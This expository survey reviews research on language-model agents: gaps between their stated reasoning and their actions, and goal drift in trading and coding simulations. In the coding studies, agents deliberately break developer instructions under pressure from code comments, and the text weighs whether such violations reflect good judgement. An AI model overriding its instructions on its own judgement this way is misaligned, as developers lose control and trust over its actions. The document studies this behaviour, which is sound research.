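A language model may write out a correct calculation of which action is best and then take a different one. This resembles a person judging that she should keep to her diet and eating the pie anyway. Researchers call it the knowing-doing gap, where "knowing" means only that the right answer appears in the model's text or that someone can extract it from the network.

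### One policy for reasoning and action

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and uses the resulting probabilities to pick the next one. When the model works as an agent, it receives a prompt containing a description of the situation and instructions to write some reasoning, then an action in a fixed format. A separate program finds the action in the text and carries it out.

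If $c$ is the prompt, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the action, then

$$\pi(r, a \mid c) = \pi(r \mid c)\;\pi(a \mid c, r)$$

The same network computes both factors. It takes the reasoning as input when it generates the action, so the reasoning can influence the action. But so can the rest of the prompt, including any record of earlier choices, and nothing outside the network checks that the action follows from the reasoning. MuZero's designers made its moves depend on the results of its search, whereas in a language model only training can connect a calculation to the action.

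Reinforcement learning usually treats the reasoning and the action as one output. If a model reasons badly but happens to choose a good action, the reward strengthens the bad reasoning along with the action.

### Pressing the best button so far

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between knowing the better action and taking it in Google's 2024 Gemma 2 models, using versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model was instructed to earn as much as possible in 50 presses, choosing each time among 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons. Every button paid random amounts around its own fixed average, and the prompt listed the earlier presses and their payouts.

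To do well, an agent has to try enough buttons to find a good one. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm does this by giving button $i$ the score

$$\text{UCB}_i = \bar r_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the button's average reward so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. At $t = 11$, a button that has averaged 0.5 over four presses scores about 1.6, while one that paid 0.2 on its only press scores about 2.4. An untried button has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button before it repeats any.

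The Gemma models stopped exploring much sooner. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger models tried 65%, with few new buttons tried after the first ten presses. Without written reasoning, all three models tried only about 25%. Schmied and colleagues call this greediness, meaning that a model keeps choosing the best option it has found so far. Greediness depends partly on the wording of the task, as the 27B model tried almost 90% of the options when they had numbers instead of colours.

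The smallest model, with 2B parameters, also had a frequency bias. When the researchers gave it histories of random button presses with the last press repeated up to 100 times, it chose the repeated button up to 96% of the time, even when another button in the history had given a higher reward. For the 27B model the figure was 14%, close to the 10% expected by chance, but the 27B model was still greedy.

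To measure the gap between knowing and doing, the 27B model was told to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Its reasoning counted as correct if the button it scored highest was the right one, and 87% of its calculations were correct. Yet after a correct calculation, the model pressed the best button only 21% of the time and made the greedy choice 58% of the time. The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%.

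A press counted as greedy only if it was not the best one but had the highest score among the buttons already tried. That can happen only while some button is untried, so every greedy error was a failure to try a new button. In another test, the researchers made the models try each button once at the start. The 27B model, which rarely tried new buttons on its own, then used those results to do almost as well as UCB.

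In one published model response, the fault may lie in the reasoning that came before the action. The model correctly gave the untried buttons an infinite score, but then wrote that green, which it had already pressed seven times, had the highest score. It pressed green, which followed from its stated conclusion but contradicted its calculation. Comparing scores with actions cannot distinguish this error from an action that ignores the reasoning altogether.

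### Training on self-written reasoning

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning on the reasoning and actions they produced. Reward came from the buttons, with a penalty of 5 for a response with no valid action. Training increased the reward both models received. The share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points, although its exploration first declined during training. When the history contained no more than ten repetitions, it chose the repeated button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but its bias toward that button remained strong after many repetitions.

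Written reasoning was important to this improvement, since a 2B model trained to act without it barely matched the untrained model that reasoned. A reward bonus of 1 for each new button the model tried also helped, raising the share of buttons it explored from 50% to 70%. Rewarding good outcomes alone had evidently not made the model explore as much as it could.

The researchers conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured that gap in the 27B model and report training gains for the two smaller models. The smaller models' better choices could come from better calculations, a closer link between calculation and action, or a stronger tendency to try new buttons.

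*PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three options on the 2024 model Qwen 2.5-7B. Most of the shortfall came from the model failing to work out which option was best. Its reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of steps, and it acted correctly in 41.6% of those. For a version trained to read research papers, the figures were 16.5% and 50.3%. Guessing would identify the best of three options a third of the time, so many responses probably contained no usable calculation.

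Newer reasoning models also have trouble exploring. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that they mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. But how strongly a trace expressed an intention to explore did not correlate with how rare or novel the model's choices were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. All three correlations became positive when the researchers gave a model a tool that estimated uncertainty, so at least part of the problem was that the model could not identify which choices would be informative. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of models and people, in which models that reason at length behaved more like people in simple choice tasks but still struggled to direct their exploration in complex ones.

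### Comparing the whole task with its parts

A low score can mean that a model is unable to do a task or that it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring performance against what the model's own abilities would allow:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

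Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's score, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the score from random choices, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the score the model would get if it used its abilities fully. A value of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, and two models both build towers averaging 16 cm. One model estimates heights well enough that it could average 17 cm, so it achieves half of its possible gain over random choice and its goal-directedness is 1/2. The other estimates heights so poorly that it can't average more than 16 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.

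To find $R_{\text{able}}$, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. In the tower task, a model could measure blocks any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. They first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. Other tasks required dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or building the towers despite random disturbances and distracting text.

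Taking four readings of each block instead of one raises the chance that a 10 cm block appears taller than a 9 cm block from about 77% to about 93%. Yet every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower.

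The tests took place in March and April 2025 on models released between early 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers but lost that advantage when they also had to choose the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a general property of each model.

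The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If the model also made too little effort when estimating a single block, the simulation would underestimate its ability and overstate its goal-directedness. The method also assumes that combining the parts requires no ability that the separate tests missed. This second assumption is less of a problem for the evidence from measurement, because a model that can request three readings in one task needs no new skill to request three in another.

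Everitt and colleagues tested whether longer conversations caused the shortfall by leading Gemini models through the parts of the task one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length was not the full explanation. Encouragement had a modest effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its measured ability. The researchers add that training may have given models aims that compete with careful measurement, such as keeping answers short.

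### Useless keys and inaccurate maps

An agent can also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at ICML. The model saw a whole maze as text and chose one step at a time. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97% in seven-by-seven grids to 79% in fifteen-by-fifteen grids, and from 100% in mazes without inner walls to 67% in the densest mazes.

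The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes alter the directions the agent must take but keep the shortest route the same length. None of the changes made a significant difference to performance across 300 pairs of grids. If the agent had a strong habit of heading one way, like the maze-solving mouse, its performance should have changed. But the mouse's habit came from one-sided training, and there is no reason to think GPT-OSS-20B's training was similar.

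Objects had more influence than directions. Some grids contained a key, which the agent picked up by stepping on it.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

The agent handled the key almost perfectly when it was needed. When there was no door, the agent usually left the key alone, but 75% of its few suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained at length how keys work and stressed picking one up before approaching a door. The 67.3% is harder to interpret, because taking the key on an equally short route added no steps and the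 study does not report how often the agent took that route without the key.

The researchers trained probes to predict what each square of the maze contained from the model's activations. Before the model reasoned, the probes were about 75% accurate and, on average, placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. After it reasoned, their accuracy fell to 60%. Other probes became better at predicting the next move, with accuracy rising from 41.5% to 66.5%, but worse at predicting five or more moves exactly. Reasoning may have replaced information about the whole maze with information about the next step. However, the probes read only three tokens at each stage, and the model could still use the grid in its prompt.

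On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map decoded by the probes. Arghal and colleagues infer that an inaccurate map, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explains many failures. That is plausible, but some matches would occur by chance, especially in open grids, where two of the four moves are often optimal. The agent's moves also fitted the real maze better than the decoded map, and most moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real maze. The probes therefore missed some of the information the agent was using.

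Changing the activations did not clearly establish causation. Replacing them in a single layer changed the action in none of 456 attempts, and replacing them in every layer always changed it.

### Which action the reasoning settles on

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, 2026) again tested GPT-OSS-20B in a grid with a key and a door, to separate wrong beliefs from failures to act on them. They decoded a probability for each possible state of the grid from the model's activations and used its choices to estimate how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the expected value lost by not taking the best action given those beliefs. For example, suppose the activations indicate a probability of 0.8 that going right leads to a state worth 1 and going left to one worth 0, and a probability of 0.2 of the reverse. Going right has an expected value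 of 0.8 and going left 0.2, so an agent that goes left has a gap of 0.6.

The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to act at once and 0.27 when it reasoned first, even though its decoded beliefs were less certain after reasoning. However, the estimated values predicted only 45% of new choices with reasoning and 29% without it, while guessing among four moves would give 25%. A large gap may therefore mean that the estimated values were wrong, not that the model acted against them. This is a version of Reid's problem, because the values are inferred from some choices and predict others poorly.

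Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose immediately. Early in the reasoning, the model gave its eventual action an average probability of 0.35, which rose to 0.92 by the last quarter. In a typical decision, the preferred action stopped changing about halfway through. When the model stated a choice in words, its preference had nearly always settled beforehand, typically about 500 tokens earlier. The reasoning still influenced the choice. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's forced choice tended to follow it.

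### Habit, weak ability or an unclear task

None of these studies included a devaluation test, so they can't establish habit in the psychologists' sense. Greediness fits that definition poorly, because the greedy choice depends on the rewards each button has given. It looks more like a drive towards visible reward, whose target changes with the record in the prompt. Frequency bias is closer to habit, since the 2B model repeated a press that had earned poor rewards. But the researchers had written the history of presses in the prompt, so no reward had strengthened the press. Schmied and colleagues attribute the bias to pretraining, in which continuing a pattern is often the right prediction.

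An unclear task can explain some of the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues had to hint to their models that the first arrangement of blocks might not be the best one, and the labels on the buttons changed how much Gemma explored. A lack of clarity is a weaker explanation for the errors the 27B model made when it had been told to follow UCB and had calculated the scores correctly.

Weak ability is the hardest explanation to exclude, because a model can know the relevant facts but be unable to combine them into a choice. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested this on 17 fast systems, most of them designed to pick from a list of actions without writing any reasoning, and on GPT-6.1 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI reasoning model. For each of 19,663 situations, they asked separately what the agent should do next and what was true, such as whether its last action had worked.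 GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly 88% of the time, and in 85% of its errors it had answered every factual question correctly.

The 85% figure does not by itself show a large gap between knowing and doing, because the model answered all the factual questions correctly in 94% of situations. If its errors were unrelated to misreading, about 94% of them would occur in those situations. The model chose wrongly in about 10% of the situations it read correctly and 30% of those it misread, so misreading still mattered.

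A model that answers questions correctly but then chooses the wrong action hasn't necessarily failed to act on what it knows. Li and colleagues point out that the questions must cover everything the decision depends on. They propose a test that doesn't involve the model, which is to look for two situations that have the same factual answers but no correct action in common. If such a pair exists, those answers can't determine what to do. In one set of household tasks, telling a fast system called JEV its next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 percentage points, while no set of facts added more than 5.

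They also generated situations in which the facts did determine the action. Some systems could answer every factual question and always chose correctly when given only the facts. When they had to work from the full history, their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 points. Giving them their own factual answers recovered 15 to 28 points, and a simple program that worked out the action from those answers was right at least 96% of the time. These systems could use the facts once someone had set them out, but couldn't reliably extract and combine them in a single pass, so their errors are better described as an inability to put the information together than as an unwillingness to act on it.

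That description does not fit the models that took too few measurements of the blocks. They had already shown they could take more, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had written that it probably should.

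## Language-model agents whose instructions conflict with trained values

A developer can tell a language model to do something that its training discourages. For example, the instructions might require a coding agent to write passwords into a program, although the model would normally keep them out. The agent then has a goal from its instructions that conflicts with a tendency it learned in training.

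Language-model agents allow a more direct test than the mazes did. The cheese-seeking mouse acquired both its tendencies in the same training, and no instruction could change what it pursued. With a language model, researchers can reverse the goal by rewriting a sentence, without changing the network or the task. If the model ranks security and obedience in a fixed order, it should favor the same one whenever they conflict. If their weights depend on the situation, its choice should vary with the rest of the context (everything the model receives as input, including the record of its own earlier actions).

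Outsiders seldom know exactly what a commercial model's training rewarded, so they usually have to infer its trained values from its behaviour.

### Profit against emissions

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its instructed goal. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated hedge fund, where the agent buys and sells stocks each quarter. Its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The fast-growing stocks belong to companies with high emissions, so the agent can't do both.

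In the simplest setting, the agent trades for 30 quarters while news items and messages favour the other goal. None of them directly tells it to change its goal. The drift score is

$$GD = \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}}$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that suit its instructed goal. If it invests 80% this way in a run without pressure and 60% in the matching run with pressure, the score is 0.2. Negative differences count as zero.

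The study tested four models from 2024. When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to pursue profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to reduce emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. The stronger models drifted more from the profit goal. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.9, while GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored between 0.5 and 0.6. A firmer prompt, which called the goal the agent's only one and told it to ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every case.

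The models drifted further towards low emissions than towards profit, which may be because training gave them some concern for the environment. But Arike and colleagues note that the messages differed between the two versions, so one set may just have been more persuasive. The agents also drifted in both directions, so a preference for one goal can't fully explain the drift.

### When the agent has to change course

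In a second setting, the agent had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to reducing emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted from 2 to 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters after it. They used the firmer prompt throughout. The longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens.

Drift increased with the length of the profit phase, but the models differed greatly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its investment decisions in 240 runs, and it left only a small part of its old stocks unsold in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without messages favouring profit. Claude 3.5 Haiku invested new money almost perfectly without such messages, but left more of its old stocks unsold as the profit phase grew longer. Across models, this drift through inaction was greater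 than drift through new investments.

Forgetting the instructions doesn't explain every failure. After one of the longest runs, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly described both phases and then reported that it was choosing stocks for growth alone.

The results depend on a narrow sample of histories. To keep starting conditions the same, the researchers recorded a single profit phase for each model and continued all 20 test runs from it.

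### Copying earlier behaviour

A long profit phase puts more text between the agent and its instructions, fills its portfolio with the wrong stocks and gives it many examples of itself pursuing profit. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these effects. Drift was much lower in nearly all cases when they replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. When they kept the portfolio but deleted the record of how the agent had built it, drift no longer rose clearly with the length of the phase. The most likely cause of the drift is therefore the record of the agent's own behaviour.

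The researchers also replaced the agent's past replies with meaningless strings. The agent drifted more when the record contained more of these strings. This shows that agents copy their own past replies, but not that they copy a goal, because an agent that answers with gibberish fails to trade, which is scored as drift. The researchers then compared each model's drift in this test with its drift in the original setting. They call the evidence suggestive, but they used only five phase lengths, and most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

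Imitation of context is a model's tendency to continue patterns in its input. Frequency bias, the smallest Gemma model's tendency to press whichever button its history repeated, is a simple case. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied imitation in a task that doesn't involve values. At each turn, a model looks up the number assigned to a word and adds it to a running total. The researchers gave models artificial records of their earlier answers, with a chosen proportion of errors.

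The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if it properly updated the previous total, even a wrong one, so earlier errors did not automatically make later answers wrong. Very large models stayed almost perfectly accurate with a long record of correct answers but still got worse when it contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at the task rather than continue the text. Another possibility is that earlier answers had less influence because the record left out the reasoning behind them.

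An agent that obeys at first can also keep obeying by imitating its own earlier actions. Suppose an instruction gives the instructed action a lead of 2 logits over the only alternative. A trained value adds 1 to that lead if it favours the instruction and subtracts 1 if it opposes it. Imitation adds 4 if the agent has always obeyed so far and subtracts 4 if it has always disobeyed. When the trained value opposes the instruction, the chance of obeying is then about 99.3% after consistent obedience and 5% after consistent disobedience. When the value favours the instruction, the chances are about 99.9% and 27%.

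| Record of earlier actions | Value opposes the instruction | Value favours the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Always obeyed | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Always disobeyed | 0.05 | 0.27 |

An agent like this could pass a very long test if it started well, and then fail as soon as it took over from an agent that had disobeyed.

### Taking over from an agent that drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, into a trading simulation with instructions to maximise profit. All of them showed almost no drift under direct pressure for 30 quarters. The researchers then had each model continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted towards low emissions. Inherited drift is drift that an agent picks up from another agent's record in this way.

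Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted direct pressure but generally moved further from the profit goal after taking over. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. When GPT-4o mini's record included a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters.

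Some of this drift came from the inherited portfolio. The study scores the agent's current position, so stocks that GPT-4o mini bought count against its successor until the successor sells them. In the 32-quarter test, the models that failed to recover put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. In a related run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B identified poor stocks to sell, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. That looks more like a narrow reading of the instructions than a change of goal. GPT-5 mini likewise recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the money to invest included existing holdings.

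A model's record of its own past actions can also keep it pursuing an old goal after its instructions change. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at switching, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. The models received no new message about the change, so those that failed to switch may not have noticed it.

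Adherence to the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a system prompt takes priority over a user's message, was a poor predictor of resistance to drift. The researchers tested adherence by telling models to maximise profit in the system prompt and to minimise emissions in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, even though it tended to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, although they had switched goals reliably when the system prompt changed. The test did not include the reverse arrangement, with emissions in the system prompt and profit in the user message, so a model that followed the user may have been favouring low emissions rather than the user.

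Inherited drift was also much weaker in a second simulation, of an agent ordering the queue in a hospital emergency room. Its instructions were to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to prioritise those in greatest medical need. Most of the newer models kept to the instructions, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund.

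### Coding agents and asymmetric drift

Training may not have strongly instilled the values of profit and low emissions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) chose values that developers are more likely to have trained for, pairing utility with privacy, convenience with security, and efficiency with security. An agent received a standing instruction that favoured one value in a pair and then completed 12 programming tasks in random order. In the utility and privacy pair, for example, it had to send out user records either intact or anonymised.

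Each pair had four conditions, because the instruction could favour either value and the agent worked with or without pressure from code comments that argued against the instruction. The researchers ran each condition ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. A program checked the code for violations, and a second language model judged whether each violation was deliberate. Refusing a task counted as neither obeying nor violating.

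When instructed to favour utility over privacy, GPT-5 mini never violated the instruction without pressure but almost always did under pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted significantly under pressure. When instructed to favour privacy, both models almost always obeyed, with or without pressure. This pattern is asymmetric drift, in which an agent abandons an instruction that opposes a particular value more readily than one that supports it.

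Tests that set convenience against security gave a similar result. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly violated the instruction to favour convenience, while models drifted little when instructed to favour security. Violations of the convenience instruction also rose without pressure in GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1, but the judging model did not classify these violations as deliberate, so they may have been mistakes.

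GPT-5 mini changed most clearly over time when its instruction favoured efficiency over security. With pressure, it started with no violations and by the ninth task violated the instruction in every run. Violations that the judging model classed as openly planned rose in the same way. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely violated either instruction in this pair, except in one Grok run with violations at every step.

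Grok Code Fast 1 was also an exception on privacy. In the pair that set privacy against utility, the judging model found deliberate violations by Grok only when the instruction favoured privacy and the pressure favoured utility. Security and privacy therefore do not take priority in every model.

### Ranking, exception or imitation

These results have at least three possible explanations. The agents might rank their values in a stable order, they might reasonably judge that a situation calls for an exception, or they might imitate what appears in their context.

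GPT-5 mini's behavior is better explained by it giving security and privacy more weight than emissions, with comments in the code increasing that weight, than by a strict ranking of its values. A strict ranking of privacy and obedience would have led it either to break the utility instruction even without pressure or to follow it even under pressure, and it did neither. The same model almost never drifted in the trading simulation, so it isn't generally susceptible to arguments against its instructions.

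The evidence for this account is partly circular. Saebo and colleagues infer which value a model prefers from the asymmetry itself, so that preference can't also explain the asymmetry. Reid made the same objection to explaining actions by the strongest motive. Giving each agent the same programming tasks with no instruction about privacy, and recording how often it anonymises the data, might provide an independent measure.

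Standing tendencies can resist instructions. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) profiled how 18 models carry out everyday tasks, such as whether they ask questions or state their assumptions. Profiles built from half the tasks matched the same model's profile on the other half about 90% of the time. The researchers then told Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behaviour on each of 23 dimensions, and the average rate of these behaviours rose only from 3.6% to 23.0%. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4%, but citing sources throughout an answer rose only from 4.1% to 6.6%. These are working habits rather than values, and some of the requested behaviours may just be harder. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests something closer to values, found that the same model can show strikingly different priorities in multiple-choice questions and in tasks where it acts. This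 is evidence against a single order of priorities that holds in every setting.

The second explanation is that an agent treats the pressure as evidence. A careful engineer who found warnings in the code might also doubt that the developer still wanted the instruction followed. Exposing passwords or personal data is hard to undo, while too much caution usually does little harm, so good judgement could produce the same asymmetry as a trained preference. GPT-5 mini openly planned its violations, which fits this explanation, but a deliberate violation can still be unreasonable. Grok Code Fast 1 exposed personal data even though its instructions allowed no exceptions to anonymisation, which is much harder to defend.

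An experimenter could keep the comments the same and vary whether the danger is real, for instance by making it clear that the records belong to invented customers. An agent that was judging the consequences should then go back to following the instruction, while one trained to react to any mention of privacy should continue not to follow it.

Imitation is the best-supported explanation in the trading simulation. Qwen3-235B moved towards low emissions when it inherited a record of low-emission investing, and it stuck to profit when its own record showed profit-seeking. A fixed preference between the two goals can't explain both results. The pressure favoured the same goal as the record in both cases, but pressure alone had not moved this model away from profit. A reasonable exception is also a poor explanation of the running totals, because nothing could justify a wrong sum.

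An agent's imitation of its own earlier violations can't start the drift in the coding tasks, because the agent begins with none to copy. Imitation also can't explain why, among agents with equally clean records, those given one instruction abandon it while those given the opposite instruction keep to it. A trained value, a judgement about the situation or both must produce the first violations, which imitation may then multiply. The rise in violations over time doesn't show how much imitation contributes, because with each task the agent has seen more arguments as well as more of its own violations.

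A test could separate these two explanations by giving GPT-5 mini, at the ninth task, a record with all the same comments but with code that had followed the instruction every time. If the model went back to obeying, its earlier violations had been sustaining the drift, but if it still broke the instruction, the accumulated arguments in the comments would be enough to sustain it.
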